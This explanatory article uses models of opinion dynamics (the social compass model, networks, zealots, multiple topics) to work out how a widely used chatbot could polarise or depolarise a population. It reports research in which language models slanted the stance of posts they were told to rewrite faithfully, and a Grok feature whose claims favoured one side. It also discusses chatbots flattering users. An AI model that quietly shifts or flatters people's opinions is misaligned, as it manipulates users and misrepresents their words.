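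In an aligned population with $s=11$, the degree of consensus at a social influence of 2 is 0.09, compared with 0.87 when everyone's conviction is 1. Nearly all of that 0.09 comes from the one person in 12 who has turned most of the way, while the other 11 have hardly moved. The threshold is the same in both populations, but crossing it makes almost no difference to public opinion when $s=11$.

### Who listens to whom

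In their 2025 paper, Ojer and colleagues placed people with aligned views on a social network, where only direct contacts influence one another. The threshold becomes

$$\lambda_c=\frac{\lambda_c^{\text{mixed}}}{\Lambda}$$

where $\lambda_c^{\text{mixed}}$ is the threshold when everyone influences everyone, and $\Lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the network. To find $\Lambda$, write the network as a table with a 1 for each pair of people who are in contact and a 0 for each pair who are not. The largest eigenvalue of this table measures how much a disturbance grows as it passes from people to their contacts.

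Social influence is now measured per contact, which makes the thresholds look smaller. If everyone has ten contacts, $\Lambda$ is 10 and the threshold is 0.1 per contact, so the total influence needed is still 1, as before. The network changes this total only when $\Lambda$ is larger than the average number of contacts, which happens when some people are hubs with far more contacts than others.

Ojer and colleagues simulated the model on 25 real networks with between 874 and 3.2 million members, and the thresholds closely matched the formula. The table gives the formula's thresholds for four of these networks, with everyone's conviction set to 1. The last column is the threshold multiplied by the average number of contacts, which would be 1 in a network without hubs.

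| Network | Average contacts | Λ | Threshold per contact | Total pull on an average member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer friendships, Romania | 6.0 | 18.6 | 0.054 | 0.32 |
| Brightkite friendships | 7.4 | 101.5 | 0.010 | 0.07 |
| Twitter during a 2014 climate march | 6.4 | 159.8 | 0.006 | 0.04 |
| YouTube friendships | 5.8 | 464.9 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Hubs lower the threshold because they have so many contacts. A Brightkite user with 1,000 friends would feel a pull of up to 10 at the threshold, which outweighs a conviction of 1. Such a user hears a fair sample of the population, moves to the position between the camps, and then draws 1,000 other people towards it. Ojer and colleagues confirmed that hubs were responsible by starting with 10,000 people who had ten contacts each and gradually moving links from less connected people to better connected ones. The threshold fell and then levelled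 off.

However, these thresholds mark only the very start of a consensus. In the simulations, a population counted as depolarising once $r$ exceeded one in a million. At Brightkite's threshold, a user with the average number of friends would turn by at most four degrees even if all those friends already agreed. In Ojer and colleagues' simulations, the hubs come close to consensus while people with few contacts remain in their original camps, some of them even when social influence is far above the threshold.

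The simulations also treated links as two-way in the 13 of the 25 networks that consist of one-way links, such as follows or retweets. This assumes that a celebrity with a million followers listens to all of them. Real celebrities mostly don't listen to their followers, and a hub that doesn't listen has no way to find the middle position.

Hubs can also obstruct consensus. In other simulations, Ojer and colleagues gave the best-connected people one view and the least-connected people the opposite view, with the two camps still equal in size. The threshold rose by a factor of up to about 15. Hubs tend to be connected to other hubs, so they now heard mainly their own opinion. The effect was strongest in networks with very large hubs and negligible in those where connections were spread more evenly.

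### Zealots in a majority-rule model

In the social compass model, zealots spread over both camps always make consensus harder. Shekatkar (2019), in *Do zealots increase or decrease the polarization in social networks?*, found a less uniform effect in a single-topic model. In this model, each person is for, against or neutral, and in every round adopts the majority view among themselves and their contacts. Zealots keep the first view they take.

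If everyone starts with a random view in a dense network, where each person has many contacts, one side normally wins almost everywhere. A few zealots prevent this and so raise polarisation, but many zealots lower it. In a sparse network, even a few zealots lower polarisation, and adding more lowers it further. If only two people disagree at the start and everyone else is neutral, zealots have almost no effect in a sparse network and raise polarisation modestly in a dense one. Zealots have a much larger effect when they are hubs. When people start with random views, a few zealot hubs raise polarisation sharply, because both sides have some and neither can take over.

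Shekatkar's results differ from those of the social compass model partly because the two measure polarisation differently. Shekatkar multiplies how evenly the population is split by how much like-minded people tend to be in contact with each other. If everyone is a zealot with a random view, the population is split about evenly but allies and opponents are well mixed, so this measure is close to zero. The degree of consensus would also be close to zero, which counts as full polarisation in the social compass model. So when zealots "lower polarisation" in Shekatkar's model, they may be breaking up like-minded clusters without bringing anyone closer to agreement. Shekatkar considers the model too simple for much practical use, but it shows that the number of zealots alone doesn't determine their effect.

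### Separate communities

Sampson and Restrepo put the four cross-cutting camps into two communities of equal size. In terms of the earlier example, everyone in the first community favours the petrol tax, everyone in the second opposes it, and each community is divided over military service. Influence between the communities is a fraction $\mu$ of the influence within them.

The formula gives a threshold of 2 when $\mu=1$, about 2.5 when $\mu=0.5$ and about 8.3 when $\mu=0.1$. The threshold grows without limit as contact between the communities disappears, but as long as there is some contact, strong enough social influence unites them.

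The first part of that increase is misleading, because weakening the outside influence also reduces the total influence. At $\mu=0.5$ each person receives only three-quarters as much as at $\mu=1$, and the threshold measured by total influence is slightly lower, at 1.9. At $\mu=0.1$ it is about 4.6, so there the separation itself is a serious obstacle.

The range of social influence in which polarisation and consensus are both stable narrows as contact weakens. Divided communities are therefore harder to unite, but less prone to hysteresis if they do unite. No one has tested this on people. In AIP's *Studying opinion dynamics using coupled oscillator techniques* (2026), Sampson hopes the work will inspire new experiments.

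### More than two topics

A person's arrow has one component for each topic, so with more topics it can turn in more directions. Ojer and colleagues found that aligned views depolarise continuously, with a threshold of 1, however many topics there are. For $D$ cross-cutting topics, the threshold is $D/(D-1)$, and the jump at the threshold shrinks as $D$ grows. The jump sizes below come from solving their equation with everyone's conviction set to 1.

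| Cross-cutting topics | Threshold | Consensus just after the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 1.25 | Rises from 0 without a jump |

The model is simplified to two opposite camps per topic, or ten camps for five topics, although five for-or-against questions allow 32 combinations of views. The equation is the same with all 32 camps. A consensus on any one of the five topics still lies 63 degrees from half of the camps and 117 degrees from the other half, as it does with ten.

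The limit of five topics and the earlier limit of a 0.6 correlation between two partly aligned topics are the same condition. If an arrow of length 1 represents each person's views, the average squared component of these arrows along a direction is the share of the variation in views that lies along it. The shares for $D$ perpendicular directions add up to 1. Consensus starts to form in the direction with the smallest share, $m$, at a threshold of $1/(1-m)$. A jump at the threshold requires $m$ to be greater than one-fifth. Two topics with a correlation of 0.6 have an $m$ of exactly one-fifth, and so do five cross-cutting topics.

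The smallest of $D$ shares can't be larger than $1/D$. So with five or more topics, no pattern of alignment can produce a jump at the threshold, as long as convictions are equal and every camp faces an opposite camp of the same size. A jump beyond the threshold is still possible, as in the population with camps of 40, 10, 10 and 40, where consensus grew gradually before it jumped.

Real politics involves many topics, and views on them are partly aligned, so some combination of views will divide people very little. This makes $m$ small. If $m$ is 3 per cent, the threshold is 1.03, close to the lowest possible value for equal convictions. Taken at face value, the model therefore predicts that a politically divided country would depolarise gradually, starting at a fairly low level of social influence. Consensus would form on whatever divided people least at the start, while they came to care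 less about their main disagreements.

It is unclear, though, which topics to count. Sampson and Restrepo's example of a topic unrelated to gun control is whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Suppose a population has cross-cutting views on the petrol tax and military service, and people also hold equally strong and unrelated views on pineapple. Including pineapple lowers the threshold from 2 to 1.5 and the jump from 0.90 to 0.69, although the two political disputes have not changed. This is because the model links all topics through an arrow of fixed length, so a person who becomes more concerned about one topic must become less concerned about the others. The count should therefore include only the topics that dynamic constraint links, rather than every topic a survey asks about.

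## What a widely used chatbot does in the model

No published paper appears to add a chatbot to the social compass model, and the later version by Ojer and colleagues, with networks and more topics, has no outside influence either. The nearest precedents, which include *Teacher Knows It Best* and *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, cover a single topic. The second uses an averaging rule. Its theory treats the AI's bias as linear and gives a single final state, so it predicts no jump. The numbers below are therefore new calculations from the equations of Ojer and colleagues and of Sampson and Restrepo. They show what the model implies, and nobody has checked them against people's behaviour.

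A chatbot could act on any part of the model. It could pull all its users towards one position, make them more or less committed to their own, take up time they would have spent talking to each other, or change which views go together.

### A pull on everyone

The simplest addition is a third pull in the equation of motion:

$$\dot\theta_i=\rho_i\sin(\varphi_i-\theta_i)+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i)+h\sin(\chi-\theta_i)$$

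Here $\chi$ is the orientation that the chatbot favours and $h$ is the strength of its pull, in the same units as conviction. At $h=0.02$, the chatbot pulls at most 2 per cent as hard as the initial opinion of someone with a conviction of 1. The term assumes that everyone uses the same chatbot to the same extent.

Both parts of this idea have precedents. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, an AI system that rewrites people's posts affects the population like an "invisible neighbor" whose opinion never changes. *Synchronization in the random field Kuramoto model on complex networks* (Lopes, Lopes and colleagues, 2016) uses the same sine term to pin each oscillator to its own direction.

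A person's orientation now settles along the sum of three arrows, one each for their initial opinion, the population and the chatbot. A chatbot that urges moderation on both topics would act on conviction instead, because the centre of the compass is not a direction and so can't be represented by an arrow.

### Aligned topics: the direction of the pull matters most

In the aligned population, suppose the chatbot favours a combination that neither camp holds, against the petrol tax and for military service. It then pulls at right angles to both camps, and the self-consistency equation becomes

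$$r=\frac{\lambda r+h}{\sqrt{(\lambda r+h)^2+1}}$$

For small $r$ the right-hand side is close to $\lambda r+h$, so $r\approx h/(1-\lambda)$ below the threshold. A pull of 0.02 turns isolated people by about one degree each, which produces a consensus of 0.02. At a social influence of 0.9, people also pull each other, which adds 0.9 times the first turn, then 0.9 times that, and so on. The resulting consensus is 0.02 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.2. The full equation gives 0.17, because people become less responsive as they turn.

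| Social influence (λ) | r without a chatbot | r with a pull of 0.02 across the divide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1.1 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

This amplification also occurs in models where opinions do not lie on a circle. In *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, Michard and Bouchaud found it in a model of yes-or-no decisions, where each person weighs a private preference, a common outside influence and what others do. Imitation multiplies the effect of the common influence by a factor that grows without limit as imitation approaches a critical strength.

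With aligned topics the change is gradual, and below the threshold it is reversible. If the chatbot disappears at $\lambda=0.9$, the consensus fades to 0, losing about two-thirds of its size every 10 units of model time. Above the threshold, even a very weak pull determines which of the two possible consensuses forms. That direction remains after the pull ends, though $r$ drops back to its old value.

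If the chatbot agrees with the first camp on both topics, which is what people usually mean by a politically biased chatbot, neither camp moves in the model and $r$ stays at 0. The first camp already holds the chatbot's position, and the second is 180 degrees away, where the sine is zero.

The chatbot affects only stability. It holds the first camp in place more firmly. In the second camp, anyone who strays slightly from the exactly opposite position is pulled further away from it, which weakens the hold of their initial opinion. The camps behave as if their convictions were $1+h$ and $1-h$. The average of $1/\rho$ is then $1/(1-h^2)$, so the threshold falls from 1 to $1-h^2$, or 0.9996 for a pull of 0.02.

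The pull also does little to bring a consensus closer to the favoured camp. At a social influence of 2 and a pull ($h$) of 0.02, the consensus forms 88 degrees from that camp instead of 90. It moves closer as the pull grows, but reaches the camp only when $h$ reaches 0.41.

When people also change their minds at random, any stable consensus is still sideways. *Synchronization and spin-flop transitions for a mean-field XY model in random field* (Collet and Ruszel, 2015) analyses a magnet with the same two pulls plus noise, in which half the atoms are pulled in one direction and half in the opposite direction. When the coupling is strong enough for order to appear, the stable order is perpendicular to those two directions. At stronger coupling, states ordered along those directions also exist, but they are unstable.

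### How much of this depends on the sine

It is hard to believe that a partisan chatbot has no effect on two opposed camps. This result follows from a single assumption, that exact opposites don't influence each other. Under Friedkin and Johnsen's averaging rule, a chatbot at +1 would act like the zealot who joined the toy population, drawing both camps towards it by the same amount even though one starts much further away.

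Experiments have given conflicting results on how influence depends on the distance between opinions. In *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016) asked 89 students for their opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, showed them one other person's opinion at a time and then asked again. Over 617 exchanges, the shift towards the other person grew by about a third of a point for each point of distance, with no significant levelling-off at large distances. People at opposite ends of the scale influenced each other most, which contradicts the sine rule.

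*Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* describes older experiments on persuasive messages, and their results fit the sine better. The first experiment also found a straight line, but later ones found that opinion change peaked at a medium distance and then declined. In *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention*, Thompson, Tian and colleagues (2026) fitted several rules to 15 datasets. A straight line predicted best on some and a curve on others. On more than half of the datasets, which of the two predicted best also depended on whether the fit allowed for people attending to only one source at a time and sometimes ignoring it.

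This evidence does not test the sine rule directly, because the rule is about disagreement on two topics at once and the students saw an opinion on only one. But it gives little reason to rely on the influence being exactly zero at 180 degrees. It is safer to conclude that the effect depends on direction than that a partisan chatbot has no effect.

Even under the sine rule, the effect is zero only if the camps are exactly opposite. In the partly aligned population, with camps of 40, 10, 10 and 40, a pull of 0.02 towards one of the large camps produces a consensus of 0.005 at $\lambda=0.9$. This happens because the small camps are at right angles to the pull and respond to it. The same pull across the main divide produces a consensus of 0.057, about 12 times as much.

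### Cross-cutting topics: a temporary pull with a lasting result

In the cross-cutting population, polarisation and consensus are both stable when social influence is between 1.53 and 2. In that range, a chatbot only has to move people far enough towards consensus that their influence on each other brings them the rest of the way and keeps them there.

If the chatbot favours military service and takes no side on the petrol tax, it sits at 90 degrees, midway between two of the four camps. Its pull, $h$, changes $\lambda r$ to $\lambda r+h$ on the right-hand side of the earlier equation for four camps. At $\lambda=1.8$, a pull of 0.010 raises the degree of consensus from 0 to 0.055 and a pull of 0.014 raises it to 0.09, but a pull of 0.016 raises it to 0.86.

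Without a pull, the equation at $\lambda=1.8$ has a stable solution at 0, an unstable one at 0.22 and a stable one at 0.86. As the pull grows, the lower stable solution rises and the unstable one falls. They meet at about 0.12, when the pull is 0.0150. With a stronger pull, neither exists, so the population can only settle near 0.86. This is a saddle-node bifurcation, and the shared delusion in *Teacher Knows It Best* also ends through one.

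If the pull then ends, the consensus falls only slightly, to 0.86, and stays there. For each of several levels of social influence, the table gives the smallest lasting pull that tips the population. The third column shows how far this pull would move the average opinion about military service, on a scale from 0 to 100, if people ignored each other.

| Social influence (λ) | Smallest pull that tips | Direct effect, in points out of 100 | r just before tipping | r after the pull ends |
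|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| 1.8 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 1.7 | 0.029 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| 1.6 | 0.046 | 1.1 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| 1.5 | 0.067 | 1.7 | 0.23 | 0 |

The last row differs because consensus can't sustain itself below 1.53. A pull of 0.067 still causes a jump to about 0.75, but the consensus collapses once the pull weakens to 0.016.

These pushes are very small, and the smallest would be hard to detect in experiments on individuals. They are enough only because the population is already close to its threshold. Nobody has measured social influence in these units, so nobody knows whether any real population is at 1.8 or at 0.3. At 0.3, a pull of 0.015 would produce a consensus of less than 0.01.

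The pull must also last long enough. At $\lambda=1.8$, the consensus shrinks back to 0 unless it passes 0.22 before the chatbot disappears. A pull of 0.03, twice the minimum, takes a little over 20 units of model time to push it past 0.22. With a pull of 0.016, the population stays for a long time near the point where the two solutions met, and the whole change takes well over 100 units. An observer could see only a small, slow drift for much of that time.

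The direction of the chatbot's pull matters less here than it does for aligned topics. If the chatbot favours one of the four camps instead of a point midway between two, the camps on either side are at right angles to the pull and respond strongly. At $\lambda=1.8$, a pull of about 0.029 then tips the population, which is roughly twice the minimum needed when the pull is towards a midway point. Once the pull ends, the consensus settles midway between the favoured camp and one of its two neighbours, at random.

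### Unbalanced populations

All of this assumes that the four camps cancel out perfectly before the chatbot arrives. Sampson and Restrepo's formula for a population with a small extra group at one angle shows what happens if they don't. If the group is a share $c$ of the population and the resulting consensus is small, the degree of consensus is approximately

$$r\approx c\,\sqrt{\frac{\cos^2\gamma}{\left[1-\frac{\lambda}{2}(1-b)\right]^2}+\frac{\sin^2\gamma}{\left[1-\frac{\lambda}{2}(1+b)\right]^2}}$$

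where $\gamma$ is the angle between the extra group and the main dividing line, and $b$ measures alignment, from 0 for four equal camps at right angles to 1 for two opposite camps. The paper prints a plus sign in the first denominator, but the equations it comes from have a minus.

An extra group thus works much like a chatbot's pull. With two opposite camps, a group in line with them adds only its own size to the consensus, while the effect of a group at right angles to them is multiplied by $1/(1-\lambda)$. In one of Sampson and Restrepo's examples, with four partly aligned camps and a threshold of 1.33, the extra group is 4 per cent of the population. At a social influence of 1, the formula gives a consensus of about 0.12, three times the group's size.

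The full self-consistency equation gives the effect of this on the jump for the cross-cutting population. Suppose the extra people are all at 90 degrees, midway between two camps.

| Extra people midway between two camps | Consensus jumps up at λ of | Size of the jump | Consensus collapses at λ of |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 0 to 0.90 | 1.53 |
| 1% | 1.79 | 0.13 to 0.86 | 1.52 |
| 5% | 1.54 | 0.29 to 0.74 | 1.47 |
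| 9% or more | No jump | – | – |

A small imbalance makes the population easier to tip in one direction and harder in the other. With an extra 0.5 per cent at 90 degrees and $\lambda=1.8$, a pull of 0.007 towards 90 degrees is enough to tip it, compared with 0.015 in the balanced population. A pull the opposite way would need to be about 0.025. A larger imbalance narrows the range in which the outcome depends on the population's history, and at about 9 per cent the range disappears. Consensus then rises steeply but continuously, and it falls back the same way.

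An extra group of nine per cent gives an initial degree of consensus of 0.09, well within the limit of 0.2 that Ojer and colleagues set for pairs of survey questions. Some of their pairs started even lower, such as the questions on the health care law and bathrooms for transgender people, at 0.067, and those on religious guidance and wedding services, at 0.030. So imbalance alone doesn't rule out a jump in American polarisation, but it can combine with mixed convictions, which also smooth the transition.

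Social networks may smooth the transition further. Lopes and colleagues studied oscillators that drifted at different speeds and had preferred directions spread evenly around the circle. When all the oscillators influenced each other and the pull towards their preferred directions (pinning) was strong, order appeared abruptly. In networks with enough very large hubs, the transition was continuous however strong the pinning was. Unlike the social compass model, their model includes drift, but both have the same pull towards individual positions and use the same sine function.

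### Softer and firmer convictions

A chatbot that favours no position could still affect polarisation by changing how firmly people hold their views. Users may become less certain if it presents the other side's case well, and more certain if it flatters them.

The effect of flattery in the model depends on what the chatbot agrees with. If it endorses whatever the user currently thinks, it exerts no pull, because the pull depends on the sine of the angle between the chatbot's position and the user's, which is zero. If it keeps bringing them back to their initial opinion, the extra pull is $h\sin(\varphi_i-\theta_i)$, which adds $h$ to their conviction. *Teacher Knows It Best* treats flattery as a feedback that drives a belief ever further in one direction. The social compass model can't represent this, because it keeps each person's conviction fixed unless the modeller changes it.

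The threshold is inversely proportional to the average of $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is a person's conviction, so lowering people's conviction has a larger effect than raising it by the same factor.

| Change in conviction | Average of 1/ρ | Threshold multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of people halve theirs | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 20% of people double theirs | 0.9 | 1.11 |
| Both, in different people | 1.1 | 0.91 |

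In the last row, the chatbot weakens the conviction of as many people as it strengthens. This makes the population easier to depolarise, even though average conviction rises from 1 to 1.1. The effect would not show up in studies that report only the average change in certainty.

With aligned topics, consensus again changes gradually. At $\lambda=0.9$, halving the conviction of 20 per cent of people lowers the threshold to 0.83 and produces a consensus of 0.33, which disappears if their conviction recovers. At $\lambda=1.1$, where consensus starts at 0.42, doubling the conviction of 20 per cent of people raises the threshold to 1.11, and the consensus shrinks to 0.

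With cross-cutting topics, the same changes cause jumps. In a polarised population at $\lambda=1.8$, if 20 per cent of people lose half their conviction, the threshold falls from 2 to 1.67 and $r$ rises from 0 to 0.89. If those people later regain their original conviction, $r$ falls only to 0.86.

Flattery can turn consensus back into polarisation. When social influence $\lambda$ is 1.6, a population that has reached consensus keeps it, with $r$ at 0.76. If flattery doubles the conviction of 20 per cent of people, the lowest $\lambda$ at which consensus can survive rises from 1.53 to 1.72, so the consensus collapses and the four camps return. Restoring everyone's conviction to 1 would not bring the consensus back, because polarisation is also stable at $\lambda=1.6$.

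### Less talk between people

Time spent with a chatbot may replace time spent talking with other people. In the model this lowers social influence, which combines how often people hear each other, how often they respond and how far their opinions then move. Thompson and colleagues separated these steps. On 14 of their 15 datasets, a rule in which a person attends to one source at a time, and may ignore it, predicted opinion changes better than a rule without such steps. A chatbot could reduce social influence just by making people hear each other less often, even if they remained as open to each other as before.

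Suppose a chatbot with no political leaning lowers social influence from 1.6 to 1.5 in a cross-cutting population that has reached consensus. The degree of consensus drops from about 0.76 to 0, because 1.5 is just below the level needed to sustain consensus. Returning social influence to 1.6 does not restore consensus. Social influence would have to reach 2, or something else would have to push the population towards agreement.

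In an aligned population, the same proportional loss of social influence, from 1.25 to 1.17, reduces consensus from 0.60 to 0.52. Consensus recovers fully when social influence returns to 1.25.

Chatbots might also increase social influence, for example by helping people understand each other. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) compared networks of people, of AI agents and of both. The mixed network appeared to converge faster than the human one, which ended with the highest polarisation of the three. The experimenters ran the human and mixed networks only once each, so the difference could be due to chance. Even if it is real, the AI agents could have caused it by pulling everyone towards the same opinion, without people influencing each other more strongly.

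A real chatbot would probably do several of these things at once. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* uses a model that takes the weight people give to the AI's bias from the weight they give to each other. If 1 per cent of the weight shifts this way in the cross-cutting population at $\lambda=1.8$, social influence falls to 1.782 and the AI creates a pull of 0.018. The weaker social influence makes the population slightly harder to tip, but the smallest pull that tips it at 1.782 is 0.017, so the population depolarises.

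### Changing which views go together

Finally, a chatbot may change the alignment between topics. If it answers each question separately, users may stop adopting all of their camp's views together. If it infers a user's politics from one question and answers the next accordingly, it may align the topics more closely. In the model, either effect changes people's initial orientations, the positions to which their convictions pull them back.

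Closer alignment lowers the threshold, because people then hardly differ on some combination of views. When four camps move together in pairs, a cross-cutting population at $\lambda=1.8$ stays polarised until the correlation between the two topics reaches 0.11. It then jumps to a consensus of 0.85 and stays there even if the correlation returns to 0. If the correlation rises because the camps change size instead, consensus starts to grow gradually at 0.11 and jumps at about 0.20.

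Looser alignment has the opposite effect. Suppose two aligned camps have a social influence of 1.4 and a consensus of 0.70. As the camps split into pairs and the correlation falls, the consensus weakens to about 0.45, then collapses when the correlation reaches 0.36. It returns if the correlation rises above 0.43. At a social influence of 1.25 or less, the consensus would fade to 0 without a jump. At a social influence above 1.53, it would survive even if the topics became completely unrelated.

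A chatbot that only changed alignment could therefore turn a population that responds gradually to every other influence into one that responds abruptly.

The table lists the five routes for populations with equal convictions and balanced camps. The abrupt changes occur only when social influence is in the right range, and unequal convictions or unbalanced camps can make any of them gradual.

| What the chatbot changes | Direction | Aligned topics | Cross-cutting topics | Does undoing the change undo the effect? |
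|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls everyone towards one position | Depolarisation | Gradual, and almost absent if the chatbot favours one camp | Abrupt if the pull is strong enough | Aligned: yes, except for the direction of a consensus above the threshold. Cross-cutting: no, if λ is between 1.53 and 2 |
| Lowers conviction | Depolarisation | Gradual | Abrupt | Aligned: yes. Cross-cutting: no, if λ is between 1.53 and 2 |
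| Raises conviction | Repolarisation | Gradual | Abrupt | Aligned: yes. Cross-cutting: no, if λ is below 2 |
| Replaces talk between people | Repolarisation | Gradual | Abrupt | Aligned: yes. Cross-cutting: no, unless λ rises to 2 |
| Changes alignment | Closer alignment depolarises, looser alignment repolarises | Loosening is gradual up to λ = 1.25, abrupt from there to 1.53 | Tightening is gradual up to λ = 1.25, abrupt from there to 2 | Yes up to λ = 1.53, though sometimes at a different correlation. From 1.53 to 2, a consensus stays |

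## What other models of opinion change predict

The jumps in the social compass model come from its sine rule and its fixed convictions, and few other models use either. A prediction about chatbots is more credible if models with different assumptions also produce it. When predictions differ, comparing the models shows which assumption researchers most need to test on people.

### Topics linked by logic

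A more direct way to connect topics is to let a person's view on one feed into their view on another. Friedkin, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2016), in *Network science on belief system dynamics under logic constraints*, added such links to Friedkin and Johnsen's rule:

$$x_i(t+1)=s_i\,C\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)+(1-s_i)\,u_i$$

Here $x_i$ and $u_i$ are lists with one opinion per topic, and $C$ is a table of links between topics that represents dynamic constraint numerically. The entry in row $p$ and column $q$ is the weight that a view on topic $q$ has in forming a view on topic $p$, and each row adds up to 1. In each round, people average the opinions they hear, adjust the result so that their views on different topics fit together, and then mix in their initial opinions.

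Parsegov, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2015), in *Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, illustrate the same rule with four people who discuss fish in general and salmon in particular. They took the influence weights from an experiment with a small group and chose the links

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

so that a person's new view of salmon draws 30 per cent on what the group thinks of fish. One of the four never changes and stays at 75 for fish and −50 for salmon. Another starts at 25 for both. Without links, this second person ends at 60 for fish and −19 for salmon, won over on both counts. With links, the person ends at 39 and 12. The liking for fish spreads to salmon, the dislike of salmon spreads to fish, and the person goes on liking both.

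In this model, a chatbot is another participant, but its opinions never change. Suppose the aligned population of 100 uses the same $C$, with the petrol tax in place of fish and military service in place of salmon. Everyone's openness is 0.5, and everyone gives 20 per cent of their attention to a chatbot that favours the tax (+1) and is neutral on military service (0). If the topics had no links, the chatbot would raise everyone's opinion of the tax by 0.17 and would not change their opinion of military service. With the links, it raises their opinion of the tax by 0.13 and of military service by 0.06.

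The chatbot moves the whole population but leaves the two camps exactly as far apart as they would be without it, because both hear the same average opinion and the same chatbot. If the chatbot's position were half as extreme, it would have half the effect, and if the chatbot disappeared, opinions would return to where they were.

This smoothness holds generally. Parsegov and colleagues proved that opinions settle in a single state, determined by people's initial opinions, as long as each row of $C$ adds up to 1 and everyone is either somewhat stubborn or influenced, directly or indirectly, by someone who is. Stronger links can make the system unstable, but then opinions grow more extreme without limit instead of jumping to a new stable level.

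Opinions that respond smoothly can still change a lot. Friedkin and colleagues applied their model to American opinion on the 2003 invasion of Iraq, using three statements: that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, that the weapons were a present danger, and that an invasion would be just. In their simulation, people start out sure of the first statement, unsure of the second and opposed to the third. If beliefs about the second and third depend entirely on the first, discussion leads everyone to accept all three. When no weapons turn up, belief in all three falls together. Support for the war changes a lot because the belief it depends on changes a lot. The simulation is an illustration. It follows the course of the polls, but Friedkin and colleagues did not fit it to them.

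The same example shows how a chatbot could move its users towards the opposite of its own position. If a fixed source holds beliefs $z$ and everyone else is completely open, the others end at $Cz$. This is exact when applying $C$ twice has the same effect as applying it once, as in the Iraq example. Suppose a chatbot puts the chance that the weapons exist at 0.9, that they are a danger at 0.5 and that the war is just at 0.1. Its users take the first belief from the chatbot and infer the other two from it, so they end at 0.9 on all three and support the war even though the chatbot argues against it.

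### A slant in what people see of each other

Language models also rewrite or explain what one person says to another. Stratis Tsirtsis and colleagues studied this case in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They gave nine language models human-written texts on 13 contested topics and asked for either a social media post based on an argument or a better-written version of an existing post. They also told the models to preserve the author's voice and meaning. Five classifiers per topic then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by its similarity to texts whose stance was known. The slant is the score after editing minus the score before.

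Nearly every model shifted texts in a consistent direction on nearly every topic. In a collection of tweets, Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, moved posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. Those topics include both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so part of the slant is probably a tendency towards positive wording that has little to do with politics. Asking a model for its opinion is a poor way to predict the slant of its edits. The correlation between answers and edits was 0.41, and on atheism the models gave favourable answers but made unfavourable edits.

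Models from different companies had largely similar slants. People who use rival products might therefore be pulled in the same direction, so representing all chatbots as one is less unrealistic. However, the scores come from software, and nobody has checked whether human readers notice shifts of this size.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also audited "Explain this post", a feature of the social network X that uses the language model Grok to add context to users' posts. They ran X's published instructions five times on each of 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, and had GPT-5.4 classify Grok's 1,170 claims. For pro-choice posts, 35 per cent of the claims supported the post's position and 10 per cent opposed it, while for pro-life posts most claims were supportive and 4 per cent were opposed. After allowing for repeated measurements, they estimated that Grok's claims supported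 pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones.

They then removed each of X's four guidelines in turn. Only one, which told Grok to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives", significantly increased the slant. Without it, the two sides no longer differed significantly. The audit covers one topic and posts from 2016, but it shows that a company could quickly change the pull on a large population by editing one sentence.

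To study the collective effect, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended Friedkin and Johnsen's rule. Written with the same symbols as before, and with opinions between 0 and 1, their rule is

$$x_i(t+1)=(1-s_i)\,u_i+s_i\sum_j w_{ij}\big[m\,x_j(t)+(1-m)\,\nu\big]$$

The bracketed term is person $j$'s opinion as person $i$ sees it, after the AI has edited it. The edit keeps a share $m$ of the original and replaces the rest with $\nu$, the opinion the AI treats as neutral. Each person $i$ therefore gives weight $s_i(1-m)$ to $\nu$, which is the unchanging opinion of the "invisible neighbor".

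If everyone has the same openness $s$ and the same initial opinion $u$, opinions settle at

$$x^*=\frac{(1-s)\,u+s(1-m)\,\nu}{1-sm}$$

If stubbornness is 0.3, so that $s=0.7$, and $m=0.9$, then $x^*=0.81u+0.19\nu$. If people start at 0.40 and the AI's neutral point is 0.80, one edit moves a post from 0.40 to 0.44. Readers give the posts they see a weight of 0.7, so after one round their own opinion is 0.428. They then write posts from that opinion, the AI edits those too, and each round shifts opinion 63 per cent as much as the round before. Opinion settles at about 0.476. The total shift of 0.076 is 1.9 times the 0.04 shift that a single edit makes to a post.

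In general the network multiplies the shift from one edit by $s/(1-sm)$.

| Stubbornness (1 − s) | Multiplier at m = 0.9 | Multiplier at m = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 8.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

This model also predicts that people's influence on each other enlarges a small pull, but only if people give their initial opinions less than half the weight. Above half, the population dampens the pull. The model does not predict a threshold. In the social compass model, amplification grows without limit as social influence approaches the threshold. In this model, it does so only as stubbornness approaches zero, and opinions always return to a single final state.

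Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated about 80,000 Twitter users connected by 1.7 million follower links, using editing curves estimated from Gemma's actual edits. When 60 per cent of users let the AI edit their posts, the average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the effect of a single edit. In the formula above, a multiplier that large requires a stubbornness of about 0.1 or less. The shift was largest when users were almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side.

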